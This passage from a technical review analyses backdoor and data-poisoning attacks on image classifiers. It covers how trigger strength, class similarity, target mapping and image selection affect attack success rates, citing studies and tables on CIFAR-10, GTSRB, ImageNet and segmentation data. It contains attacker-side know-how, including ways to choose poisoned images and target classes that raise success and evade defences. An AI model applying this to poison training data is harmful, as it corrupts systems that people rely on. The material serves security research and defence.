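Here $r_{\text{poi}}$ is the classifier's error on data like its poisoned training set. This error usually shrinks as the training set grows. The constants $C$ and $a$ depend on the error measure. The term $h(t/4)$ is the probability that an ordinary input lies more than $t/4$ from its class average along the trigger's direction, taken for the class where this probability is higher. It is small when the trigger moves images well outside the range of ordinary ones.

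The distance between the classes appears only in a condition on this bound. If $D$ is that distance and $\theta$ is the angle between the trigger and the line from the target average to the source average, the bound requires $t \ge 4D\cos\theta$. At a right angle the cosine is zero, so the condition disappears, in agreement with the toy model. At 60 degrees the trigger must be at least $2D$ in size. A trigger at this angle moves target images towards the source class while they keep the target label, so the poisoned examples can conflict with real source images.

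For normally distributed data, Wang and colleagues found that the best trigger of a given size points in the direction in which ordinary data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction succeeds. They also ran a simulation in which they varied the size and angle of the trigger but not the distance between the class averages, which was fixed at six units. Errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger was at a right angle to the line between the classes. That was also the direction of least variation, so either the angle or the low variation could explain the result.

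More recent theory makes it possible to work out what happens when they are closer or further apart. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes, with a trigger at right angles to the line between them. This is the toy model with variation in every direction, a limited share of poisoned images and a penalty on large weights. With a squared-error loss, a very large training set and a negligible penalty, their formula for the weight on the trigger becomes, in the toy model's notation,

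$$w_2 = \frac{\phi t\,[s^2 + 2(1-\phi)m^2]}{(s^2+m^2)r^2 + \phi t^2[s^2 + (1-\phi)m^2]}$$

where $\phi$ is the poisoning rate and $r$ is the standard deviation of ordinary images along the trigger's direction. If $s$ and $r$ are both zero, this reduces to $2/t$, as before. Otherwise the weight does depend on $m$, and it increases as the classes move apart. But the evidence from the first feature also becomes more reliable, and the trigger has to outweigh it.

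The strength of the trigger determines which effect is larger. The table uses the formulas of Flynn and colleagues. It assumes that 5 percent of the training images are poisoned, the trigger is the same in training and testing, and variation is equal in both directions ($r = s$). The corrected columns remove ordinary classification errors.

| Trigger size | ASR, $m = s$ | ASR, $m = 2s$ | Corrected ASR, $m = s$ | Corrected ASR, $m = 2s$ |
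|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2s$ | 33% | 13% | 20% | 11% |
| $5s$ | 76% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| $10s$ | 94% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

Closer classes are easier to attack with a weak trigger, even after the correction, but with a strong trigger, separation helps the attacker slightly, as the toy model predicts. Two experiments on the same pairs of classes could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used a weak trigger and the other a strong one. This prediction is for linear classifiers, and Flynn and colleagues did not test it. Their CIFAR-10 experiments all use one pair, airplane and automobile.

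They tested how the trigger's strength in training affects the attack when the test trigger stays the same. In a ResNet-18 with 5 percent of the images poisoned, the ASR first rose with the strength of the training trigger and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. The toy model explains why the ASR can fall. The classifier gives a trigger of height $t$ a weight of $2/t$, so a stronger training trigger gets a smaller weight, and a fainter test trigger then adds too little to the score. Wang and colleagues found that stronger triggers work better, but they changed the trigger in training and testing together. On CIFAR-10, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased their success rate from 87 to 99 percent.

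The assumption that the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the classes seems reasonable for a small patch. Flynn and colleagues point out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. A trigger designed to resemble the target class would break this assumption. It would partly push images across the existing boundary, which is easier for the attacker when the classes are close together.

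### Poisoning without a trigger

Separation protects more clearly against attacks that do not use a trigger. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who add a few harmful training examples to increase a linear classifier's errors on ordinary inputs, so its results do not cover backdoors.

They first worked out the best possible attack on two equally common, normally distributed classes with a single feature, which the attacker can set anywhere between $-u$ and $u$. The best attack places all the poisoned examples at these two extremes, with the wrong labels. Usually this shifts the boundary. If it moves by a distance $b$, the error in the toy model's notation is

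$$\frac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-m}{s}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\frac{-b-m}{s}\right)$$

Shifting the boundary by one standard deviation raises the error from 16 to 26 percent when $m = s$, but only from 0.1 to 1.1 percent when $m = 3s$, because few images then lie near the boundary. An attacker who can place examples far enough out may instead reverse the classifier, so that it labels most inputs of each class as the other. Reversal causes more errors when the classes are well separated, but it is also harder to achieve, because the clean examples counteract it more strongly.

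For data with many features, Suya and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error after poisoning:

$$\text{error after poisoning} \le L_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,\ell(\text{Size})$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the unpoisoned classifier's average loss on clean data, and it tends to be small when the classes are far apart relative to their spread. The number of poisoned examples is at most $\epsilon$ times the number of clean ones. "Size" is the range of scores the unpoisoned classifier could give to the inputs the attacker is allowed to add, and the loss $\ell$ grows with this range. The limit is only an upper bound on the damage, so a high limit does not prove that a damaging attack exists.

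To compare the theory with practice, they ran the strongest known attacks on several two-class tasks, adding poisoned examples equal to 3 percent of the clean training set. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin. The separation in the table is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread, measured along the direction the classifier uses. It corresponds to $2m/s$ in the toy model.

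| Task | Separation | Error before poisoning | Increase in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 6.92 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 6.25 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Dogs and fish | 5.14 | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.44 | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Enron spam | 1.18 | 2.9% | 31.9 |

The three digit tasks fit the theory well. The digits 4 and 9 look alike, and the attacks did more than twice as much damage on that pair as on the other two. Separation does not fully explain the damage, since the attacks did more damage on the dog and fish task than on 4 and 9. This may be because the range open to the attacker, relative to the distance between the classes, was larger for dogs and fish.

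Suya and colleagues also tested the truck and ship classes of CIFAR-10. They trained linear classifiers on features from several networks, including ResNet-18s at different stages of training. Better features separated the classes more, and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between separation and the increase in error was $-0.98$. The range available to the attacker also shrank relative to the class distance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separation. The researchers describe their results on real datasets as correlations and leave the question of cause open.

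These findings are consistent with the backdoor theories. Without a trigger, the poisoned examples conflict with clean ones in the same region of feature space, and well-separated clean classes keep the boundary in place. A trigger moves the poisoned images to a region with few or no clean ones, where the classifier can learn the false labels without losing much accuracy elsewhere.

The average distance between two classes can also hide large differences within a class. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced attacks that make a classifier mislabel one group of inputs while leaving the rest mostly unaffected. Rose, Evans and Suya (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, studied which groups are easiest to attack, using linear support vector machines and attacks without a trigger.

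They generated two-class datasets with two features, varying the distance between the class centres and the share of random labels. In each dataset they divided the examples into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class within each cluster. They added poisoned examples one at a time until the classifier mislabelled at least half of the targeted group in the test data. When the class centres were close together, a few poisoned examples were enough. When the centres were far apart, groups at the edge of a class could still be easy to attack, but one in the middle required more than 800 poisoned examples, because changing its label meant mislabelling many of its neighbours too.

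The best predictor of difficulty was how much worse the classifier would have to become on clean data to mislabel the group. Rose and colleagues calculated this as the difference in loss between the unpoisoned classifier and the one the attacker wants. Group size showed no clear relationship with difficulty. They then attacked 2,736 groups in Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In two of the groups, divorced craft and repair workers and people who had never married, the unpoisoned classifier was right about every low-income person. The attack needed 281 poisoned examples for the divorced workers and 1,490 for the people who had never married.

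## When poisoned images are relabelled, do similar classes help the attacker?

The simplest relabelled attack succeeds so often that choosing a better target class can add little. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted an all-to-one backdoor in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a white 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger. When they poisoned 5 percent of the training images, the ASR averaged 97.4 percent over five runs. A better target could raise that by at most 2.6 percentage points. A worse one could lower it, but Gu and colleagues saw no sign of this when they planted a backdoor between every ordered pair of digits.

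Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, also found only small differences between targets, although theirs is a clean-label attack. Their trigger is a faint reflection, like one in a photograph taken through a window, which they added to a fifth of the target class's training images. They attacked a ResNet-34 that recognised 13 kinds of German traffic sign, using five of those kinds in turn as the target. The ASR ranged from 88.0 to 91.8 percent, while clean accuracy varied slightly more, from 81.3 to 86.3 percent. They give only one figure per target, so some of the 3.8-point range in ASR could be chance, and they did not compare the signs by similarity.

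### Backdoors with several targets

A multi-target backdoor is harder to plant, so the choice of classes can have a larger effect. Wang and colleagues studied a version with a single trigger, where the target depends on what the image shows. For example, the target might be "truck" for cats and dogs but "frog" for ships and airplanes. The ASR is the share of triggered images that the model classifies as their assigned target. For the CIFAR-10 results below, the researchers chose the targets at random or in label order.

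| Number of targets | ASR, 0.2% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 97.4% |
| 2 | under 72% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 86.7% |

With one target, the network only has to detect the square. With ten, it also has to classify the image correctly, because a triggered cat and a triggered ship have different targets. If it misclassifies a triggered cat as a dog, it will probably output the dog's target, and the attack fails. This should limit the ASR to roughly the network's ordinary accuracy. An unpoisoned ResNet-18 was 91.7 percent accurate in these experiments, not far above the 86.7 percent in the last row.

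The network also has more to learn from the poisoned images when each source class has its own target. A poisoning rate of 0.2 percent gives 100 poisoned images, which all train the network to give the same answer if there is only one target. If ten source classes each have their own target, only about ten images train the network on each pair of source and target.

In an extended version of the paper (2025), Wang and colleagues found that when the attack had one target, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images. With ten targets, the loss on poisoned images was higher than the loss on clean images early in training. Several defences rely on networks learning poisoned images unusually quickly, or on the trigger alone determining the answer. Six defences lowered the ASR of the 5 percent attack to about 12 percent or less when it had one target, but five of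 the six left the ASR above 70 percent when it had ten.

### Similar sources and distant targets

Earlier multi-target attacks usually chose each class's target at random or used the next class on the list. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why the attacks did poorly, and proposed two improvements based on class similarity.

The first is to give similar source classes the same target. Cats and dogs lie close together in feature space, so the network can separate them from everything else with a fairly simple boundary, whereas grouping dogs with trucks, which lie far apart, needs a more complicated one. If cats and dogs share a target, a triggered cat that the network misclassifies as a dog also still gets the label the attacker wants.

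The second is to choose a target class unlike the source classes. Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor sending cats and dogs to "truck" is easier to learn than one sending them to "bird", because cats and dogs share more features with birds, and the overlap interferes with learning. This contradicts the intuition that a similar class is easier to target, but it fits the idea that a network relies on a trigger most when nothing else in the picture explains the label.

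To test both ideas, the researchers trained a separate network on unpoisoned data and measured the centroid distance between every pair of classes. They grouped similar classes with a standard clustering method, then gave each group a different target to maximize the total distance from source classes to targets. They compared this mapping with the random or label-order one, keeping everything else the same.

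The published example with ten targets shows how different the two mappings can be. The label-order mapping sends airplanes to "automobile", automobiles to "bird", birds to "cat" and so on. Only two of its ten links connect an animal with a vehicle, compared with eight in the distance-based mapping. There, cats go to "ship", dogs to "airplane", birds to "truck" and deer to "automobile", and the four vehicles go to those four animals. CIFAR-10 has two more animals than vehicles, so the mapping sends the remaining two, frogs and horses, to each other.

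The next table shows the gain in ASR, in percentage points, averaged over several poisoning rates. The Tiny-ImageNet averages exclude the lowest rate, at which neither mapping worked.

| Dataset | Fewest targets tested | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 (5 targets) | 5.8 (10 targets) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (10 targets) | 17.5 (50 targets) | 5.7 (100 targets) |
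| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 (20 targets) | 14.0 (100 targets) | 6.4 (200 targets) |

Averaged over the numbers of targets, the gains were 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored networks' clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned network's.

The results did not depend much on which network supplied the distances. With five targets on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured distances with two other architectures in place of ResNet-18, and also changed the training method. The ASR on the victim changed by at most 3.3 points, and usually by less than one. The choice of network therefore seems to have little effect on which CIFAR-10 classes count as close, at least for this purpose.

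### Which of the two ideas matters more?

The gains in the table combine the effects of grouping and target choice. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-100, removing one part of the method at a time. They poisoned 2.5 percent of the training images. One version grouped the source classes at random but still chose distant targets. The other kept the similar groups but assigned the targets at random.

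With 20 targets, random grouping lowered the ASR by 23.84 points compared with the full method, while random target assignment lowered it by only 0.83. At this setting, almost all the benefit came from grouping similar source classes. That may be partly because Krizhevsky arranges the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 families of five, such as five kinds of flower, which makes 20 a natural number of groups.

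As the number of targets rose, the effect of grouping shrank and the effect of target choice grew. With 100 targets, assigning targets at random weakened the attack by 7.09 points, while grouping classes at random made a difference of less than one point. With as many groups as classes, every group contains a single class, however the groups are formed. The two versions are then the same attack, so the small difference between them must come from chance. That difference gives a rough estimate of the experiment's noise, and the 0.83-point effect of target choice at 20 targets is no larger.

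The 100-target case therefore separates the effect of target choice from that of grouping. It also uses every class exactly once as a source and once as a target, in both the random and the distance-based mapping. If images of some classes are easy to move, or some targets are easy to reach from anywhere, both mappings should benefit about equally, so the 7-point difference must come mainly from which source is paired with which target. The 20-target case lacks this balance, because the method can pick any 20 of the 100 classes as targets and may favour ones that are easy to reach.

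Ordinary mistakes cannot explain the result either, because they raise the ASR mainly when the target is close. Correcting for them would slightly increase the advantage of distant targets.

The comparison leaves open whether distance itself is the cause. Centroid distance is the same in both directions, so if relabelling cats as "ship" is a good choice, relabelling ships as "cat" is equally good. In the published ten-target example, all ten links form two-way swaps, while the label-order mapping contains none. If swaps are easier for networks to learn than long chains, the distance-based mapping would do better for a reason unrelated to similarity.

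Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of distance more directly. They poisoned 0.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave every class its own target, and compared different mappings. Mappings with a larger total distance tended to have a higher ASR. The correlation was 0.416, so distance accounted for about 17 percent of the variation between mappings. The researchers say this correlation is not statistically significant. It would pass the usual 5 percent test with 23 or more mappings, so they probably tested fewer.

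The evidence for grouping is stronger. Across 200 random ways of dividing the ten classes between two targets, the attack success rate had a correlation of 0.514 with a score for how close the classes were within groups compared with between groups.

Other results suggest that the benefit of distant targets can be small on CIFAR-10. At 0.5 percent poisoning with ten targets, the label-order mapping had an ASR of 75.9 percent, while mappings based on two other distance measures reached 77.4 and 77.8 percent. These gains are about as large as the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.5 to 1.9 points.

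Target distance may matter more on CIFAR-100 with 100 targets because each link has so few examples. The 1,250 poisoned images provide about 60 examples per target with 20 targets, but only 12 or 13 with 100. With more examples, the network may learn even a difficult link between similar classes. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doing so would require increasing the number of poisoned images along with the number of targets.

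### A study that favours similar classes

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Poisoning the Pixels* and recommended choosing pairs of classes that are close together. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image. To poison a training image, the attacker adds a trigger and relabels only the pixels of the source class, for example changing every "car" pixel to "road". The ASR is the share of source pixels that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is present.

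Zhang and colleagues expected distant classes to need stronger poisoning. They used centroid distance, as Wang and colleagues did, so the formula cannot explain why the two studies disagree. However, they averaged the features of individual pixels instead of whole images.

However, the same formula may measure something different in a segmentation network. The distance between car and road, where a larger distance means less similar classes, was 0.074, the second smallest of all. The distance between car and person was 0.192, and the distance between car and truck was larger still. Few people would say that a car looks more like a road than like a truck. The distance probably reflects which classes appear next to each other as well as which ones look alike, because a segmentation network usually computes a pixel's features partly from the area around it, and most cars are on roads.

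In their first test of class choice, Zhang and colleagues kept car as the source class and tried 11 background classes as the target, using driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset. All 11 attacks worked, with ASRs from 90.6 percent for wall to 94.3 percent for road. Road was also the closest target to car, as the researchers point out, but vegetation's ASR was within a hundredth of a point of road's, and vegetation was not among the closest classes. Pole, the second closest, had an ASR of 91.9 percent, lower than the 92.5 percent for sky. The four closest targets averaged 93.0 percent and the other seven 92.1 percent. In the attack from car to road, changing only the trigger's shape moved the ASR by up to 2.7 points, so a gap of less than one point is weak evidence that distance matters.

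Their second test kept road as the target and varied the source class. Here the differences were enormous:

| Source class | ASR with road as the target |
|---|---|
| Car | 94.3% |
| Bicycle | 79.7% |
| Bus | 78.5% |
| Person | 75.0% |
| Truck | 72.6% |
| Rider | 40.5% |
| Motorcycle | 40.5% |
| Train | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues plotted these rates against distance and found that the ASR rose with similarity. But they attribute the failure on trains to how rarely trains appear in the dataset, and the same problem could affect other classes. If a class appears in few images, the attacker has few pixels to relabel. The network also has fewer examples of it to learn from, which could change the class's position in feature space. Cars are surely far more common than motorcycles in street scenes. Frequency could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of similarity, and eight source classes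 are too few to separate the two effects.

The direction of the attack also mattered. On one network, turning cars into road had an ASR of 94.3 percent, and turning road into cars had an ASR of 98.4 percent. The second attack's ASR was also four to five points higher on two other networks. Centroid distance cannot account for this gap, which is larger than the whole range of ASRs over the 11 targets for cars. The attacks also differ in that a road covers a much larger area than a car and the trigger cannot sit on one object.

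Ordinary mistakes could add to the advantage of close pairs. Segmentation networks mislabel many pixels, especially at the borders between classes. An unpoisoned version of the best network scored 0.63 out of 1 on the standard measure of overlap between predicted and correct labels. Even without a backdoor, it would probably label some car pixels next to a road as "road".

The two studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest. When Zhang and colleagues kept the source class fixed, the distance between classes made little difference. They found large differences only when they changed the source class, which also changed the number of poisoned pixels. Wang and colleagues' one-to-one mappings use every class equally often, so they are a better test. A segmentation network might still behave differently, though, because it can use an object's surroundings to decide its label.

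### Images that change little when the trigger is added

Some studies of relabelled poisoning report that "similarity" increases success, but they measure something other than similarity between classes. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked which individual images are most useful to an attacker. They compared each image with its own triggered copy in the feature space of a network trained on clean data. An image has high similarity if adding the trigger barely changes its features. The calculation does not use the target class, which was class 0 throughout.

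The researchers first compared several ways of choosing 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1 percent of the training set) to poison. The trigger was a second picture, blended faintly into each image. Poisoning the 500 images with the highest similarity gave a higher ASR than poisoning the 500 with the lowest, but both did worse than a random choice. The researchers think the 500 most similar images were too much alike, so the network saw the trigger on too narrow a range of pictures. Picking 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images worked better than a purely random choice.

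In a wider set of tests, this last method also raised the ASR on a ResNet-18, from 94.3 to 98.4 percent with a BadNets trigger and from 82.4 to 90.6 percent with the blended one, averaged over six ways of altering images during training. These gains are as large as those Wang and colleagues obtained from distant targets.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the difficulty of the poisoned examples. If the network responds almost identically to an image and its triggered copy but the two have different labels, it has to use the trigger to tell them apart. This holds whether the new label is close to the original class or far from it, so a cat picture that produces nearly the same response with and without the trigger could be useful for a backdoor to "dog" or to "truck".

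The finding still matters for experiments on class similarity. Suppose a faint trigger changes the features of ship images less than those of cat images. A backdoor with ship as its source class might then work better than one with cat, whatever the target. An experimenter who compared only two source-target pairs could mistake this for an effect of the distance between the classes. Testing the same poisoned images with different target classes would avoid the problem.

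### How strong is the case for distant targets?

For multi-target backdoors, there is reasonable evidence that distant targets help the attacker when each link has few poisoned examples. Gains of about six points appeared on three datasets, and the 100-target ablation rules out grouping as the cause. But these results all come from one research team, and the direct correlation with distance was not statistically significant.

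The case that similar classes help the attacker is much weaker for ordinary single-target attacks. Wang and colleagues did not compare different targets for their single-target backdoor. Their main improvement, grouping similar source classes, cannot apply to an all-to-one attack, because all the source classes already share a target. An all-to-one attack also doesn't require the network to recognise the source class, a requirement that causes much of the difficulty of a multi-target backdoor.

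The argument about overlapping features could still apply when there is only one target. But in an all-to-one attack, every target is similar to at least one source class. "Truck" is unlike the six animals but similar to "automobile", and "dog" is unlike the four vehicles but similar to "cat". Averaging over all the source classes would therefore hide much of any effect of similarity.

The linear theory does not support a general rule either. In the calculations based on Flynn and colleagues' formulas, separation between the classes helped the attacker slightly when the trigger was strong, but close classes were easier to attack when it was weak. Wang and colleagues found that their method helped with all four of the other triggers they tried, but they used five targets, so the gains could have come from grouping. Triggers that covered the whole image had lower ASRs than small patches. The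 researchers thought this was because such triggers obscure the features that the network needs to recognise the source class.

A source-specific backdoor is more like the multi-target case, because the network has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger, and similar classes may make that harder. The distance from source to target could matter more than in an all-to-one attack, but the backdoor's success also depends on whether it spreads to other classes that resemble the source.

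Testing the all-to-one case would take fairly little compute. At 0.2 percent poisoning, the single-target attack of Wang and colleagues had an ASR of 87.8 percent, so a better target could raise it by at most about 12 points. Repeating the attack with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and five random seeds for each, would mean training 50 networks. Reporting the ASR separately for each source class would cover all 90 ordered pairs of classes. It would also show whether cat images with the trigger are classified as "truck" when truck is the target more often than as "dog" when dog is the target.

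## When labels are left correct, does the choice of classes matter more?

Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out than attacks that change the labels, so the choice of classes can affect the result more. Turner and colleagues found that just stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images hardly works.

The reason lies in how training adjusts a network. Most classifiers use a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the image's label. The network computes $p$ from a score $s$ for that label, and the loss changes with the score at the rate

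$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = p - 1$$

If a network already gives a stamped airplane a 99 percent probability of being an airplane, this rate is $-0.01$, and training on the image hardly changes the parameters. For a stamped frog labelled "airplane", $p$ starts close to 0, so the rate is close to $-1$, about a hundred times larger in magnitude. The network therefore learns much more about the trigger from the stamped frog than from the stamped airplane, which it can already classify by shape.

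Researchers have found two main ways around this. One is to poison target-class images that are hard for the network to recognise. The other is to alter target-class images so that the network processes them almost as if they were source images with the trigger. The first method should depend mostly on the target class, and the second on the distance between the source and target classes.

### Images that are hard to recognise

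Turner and colleagues made images harder to recognise by distorting them before adding the trigger. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, they used a separately trained network to search for the small change that raised the loss most:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person would still agree with the label. The researchers also tried using an image generator to blend each picture part of the way towards a picture of another class, such as a frog towards a horse, but this worked less well. They suggest that the blended images were too blurry to have strong features of any class. A network could then learn to follow the trigger only when an image lacked such features, and would ignore it on a clear picture of a frog. Similarly, adding a little random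 noise usually helped the attack, but adding a lot made it fail.

The network's loss on the poisoned images, measured with the trigger removed, stayed high throughout training. This shows that the network was relying on the trigger and never learned to recognise these images by their content. Poisoning all 5,000 images of the target class made the network rely on the trigger so completely that it misclassified every ordinary image of that class.

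An attacker can also look for images that are already unusual. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, assumed that the attacker has images of the target class only. They ran those images through a network pretrained on other data and gave each image $x$ a score for how isolated it was:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ images of the same class closest to $x$ in feature space, with $k = 50$, and $d$ measures the difference in direction between two feature vectors. An airplane photographed from an odd angle would probably have a high score. The table compares poisoning the highest-scoring images with poisoning random ones. In each case the researchers poisoned 10 percent of the target class and trained a ResNet-18. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign photographs in 43 classes.

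| Target class | Trigger | ASR, random images | ASR, atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 airplane | Small checkered patch | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 airplane | Faint second picture | 37.6% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10 airplane | Faint stripes | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| GTSRB class 1 | Small checkered patch | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| GTSRB class 1 | Faint second picture | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| GTSRB class 1 | Faint stripes | 48.1% | 57.1% |

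Atypical images work better for the same reason as distorted ones. A network classifies an image largely by features common in that image's class. If an airplane image lacks most of these features, the trigger becomes a useful clue to its label. The effect was even larger with Narcissus, an earlier clean-label attack that optimises its trigger. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, its ASR was 13 percent when the images were typical, 56 percent when they were chosen at random and 90 percent when they were atypical.

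### Large differences between target classes

If recognisability matters this much within a class, some classes should be better targets than others. On GTSRB, Nguyen and colleagues found attack success rates of 48.07, 43.87, 1.66 and 16.30 percent for four target classes when using randomly chosen images. The classes also differ in size, so poisoning a fixed share of each one gives different numbers of poisoned images, but the success rates don't follow the order of class size.

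The number of poisoned images also had little effect on the ASR for GTSRB class 1. With the striped trigger, increasing the poisoned share of the class from 5 to 20 percent (about 75 to 300 images) raised the ASR only from 47.6 to 48.7 percent. One possible reason is that the stripes lead even an unpoisoned network to classify some signs as class 1. Testing striped images on an unpoisoned network would show how much of the ASR comes from the poisoning.

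CIFAR-100 shows a similar gap. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports results for a clean-label version of BadNets with nine target classes. The ASR was 46.57 percent for class 60 and 96.28 percent for class 40. In the dataset's usual alphabetical numbering, class 60 is "plain" (open grassland) and class 40 is "lamp". Pictures of grassland tend to look alike, whereas lamps come in many shapes, so the result fits the idea that varied classes make better targets. However, this is only one comparison, chosen because it was extreme.

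Stronger attacks leave less room for such differences. *Checkerboard* had a mean ASR of 93 percent over the ten CIFAR-10 targets, so no target could have had an ASR below about 30 percent, and one could have been that low only if the other nine were all at 100. On ten targets from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the mean was 82.92 percent with 520 poisoned images, which allows more variation.

Each of these ASRs combines results from many source classes, so they show that the choice of target class matters, but not whether attacks succeed more often when the source class resembles the target.

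### Feature collision

The second approach does involve a particular source class. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, altered target images so that they landed close to triggered source images in feature space, a technique known as feature collision. For a target image $t$ and a source image with the trigger $\tilde{s}$, they searched for a poisoned image $z$:

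$$\min_z \lVert \phi(z) - \phi(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The function $\phi$ gives an image's position in feature space. The second condition limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$, which was usually 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the source is "lighter" and the target is "bee", the poisoned image still looks like a bee and has the correct label, but its features resemble those of a lighter with a colourful patch on it. The patch never appears in the training data. When the network learns to label this region of feature space "bee", it also learns to classify lighters that carry the patch as "bee".

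This should be easier when the two classes are close. In the toy model of the theory section, the average target image is at $(m, 0)$ and the average triggered source image is at $(-m, t)$, where $t$ is now the size of the trigger. The distance between them is $\sqrt{4m^2 + t^2}$. Suppose $t = 1$ and the permitted alteration can move an image by at most 1.5 units. If $m = 0.5$, the distance is 1.4, so the poisoned image can reach the triggered source image. If $m = 2$, the distance is 4.1, and the poisoned image gets only to about $(0.5, 0.4)$. That point is still on the target side of the original boundary, so the classifier can label the image correctly without using the trigger.

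In a real network, the limit applies to pixels, and a small change to many pixels can move an image a long way in feature space. When Saha and colleagues set the limit $\varepsilon$ to 8, 16 and 32, the poisoned networks still correctly classified 46, 44 and 42 percent of triggered source images. Allowing changes four times as large improved the attack by only about four points. If the poisoned images had stopped far short of the intended point in feature space, a looser limit should have helped more. Distance between classes may therefore matter less in practice than the toy model suggests.

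### Random pairs, hand-picked pairs and pairs of dogs

Saha and colleagues also tested class similarity directly, with three sets of ten source-target pairs from ImageNet. The first set was random and contained very different classes, such as unicycle and partridge. They picked the second set by hand to control how different the classes were in meaning, though most pairs were still dissimilar, such as warplane and French bulldog. The third contained only dog breeds, such as Siberian husky and Saint Bernard. They also tested ten random pairs from CIFAR-10.

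For each pair, they retrained the last layer of an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet (or a smaller version pretrained on CIFAR-10) to distinguish the source from the target. The network has only two possible answers, so every triggered source image it misclassifies counts as a success for the attacker, and the ASR is 100 percent minus the reported accuracy. The last column corrects for the triggered images that an unpoisoned network already misclassifies.

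| Set of pairs | Unpoisoned network sends to target | ASR | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 1.3% | 56.3% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet, hand-picked | 0.3% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet, dogs only | 5.3% | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.7% | 81.8% | 81.7% |

The dog pairs seem slightly easier to attack than the random pairs before the correction, but the two are practically equal after it. The correction is also larger for similar classes on CIFAR-10. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a network trained on clean labels classified 6.1 percent of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1 percent of triggered trucks as deer.

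With ten pairs in each set, this experiment could miss a moderate effect. The reported spread was 15 points for the random pairs and 7 for the dog pairs. If these are standard deviations across pairs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about five points. The experiment could then easily miss a true effect of five points in either direction, but it would probably have detected one of 20 points.

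The higher ASR on CIFAR-10 probably has little to do with its classes. The attack there used 800 poisoned images with 1,500 training images per class, while the ImageNet attack used 100 poisoned images and 800 clean target images. The patch also covered 6.25 percent of the image on CIFAR-10 and only 1.8 percent on ImageNet. Enlarging the ImageNet patch from 30 to 60 pixels on each side was enough alone to raise the ASR from 56 to 88 percent. The ten CIFAR-10 pairs did not include cat and dog. Saha and colleagues report only the average over all ten, so the results cannot show whether bird to frog was easier than cat to truck.

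The source class did matter in another of their experiments, in which the network classified images into 20 ImageNet classes. An attack designed for one source class had an average ASR of 69.3 percent, while one designed to work from any class reached 30.7 percent. The researchers think that source images from many classes vary too much for a small set of poisoned images to imitate them all. They also report that some of the 20 classes were easier to attack than others, which led to a spread of 14.8 points in the single-source results.

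### Networks trained from scratch

Feature collision relies on the victim's feature space staying similar to what it was when the attacker made the poisoned images. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one, the share of triggered source images that the network still classified correctly rose from 50 to 65 percent. When Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) trained the whole network from scratch on CIFAR-10 in *Sleeper Agent*, the feature-collision attack had an average ASR of 4.1 percent. The attack of Turner and colleagues had an ASR of 3.7 percent, though Souri and colleagues had made its trigger fainter to keep all the attacks within the same pixel limit.

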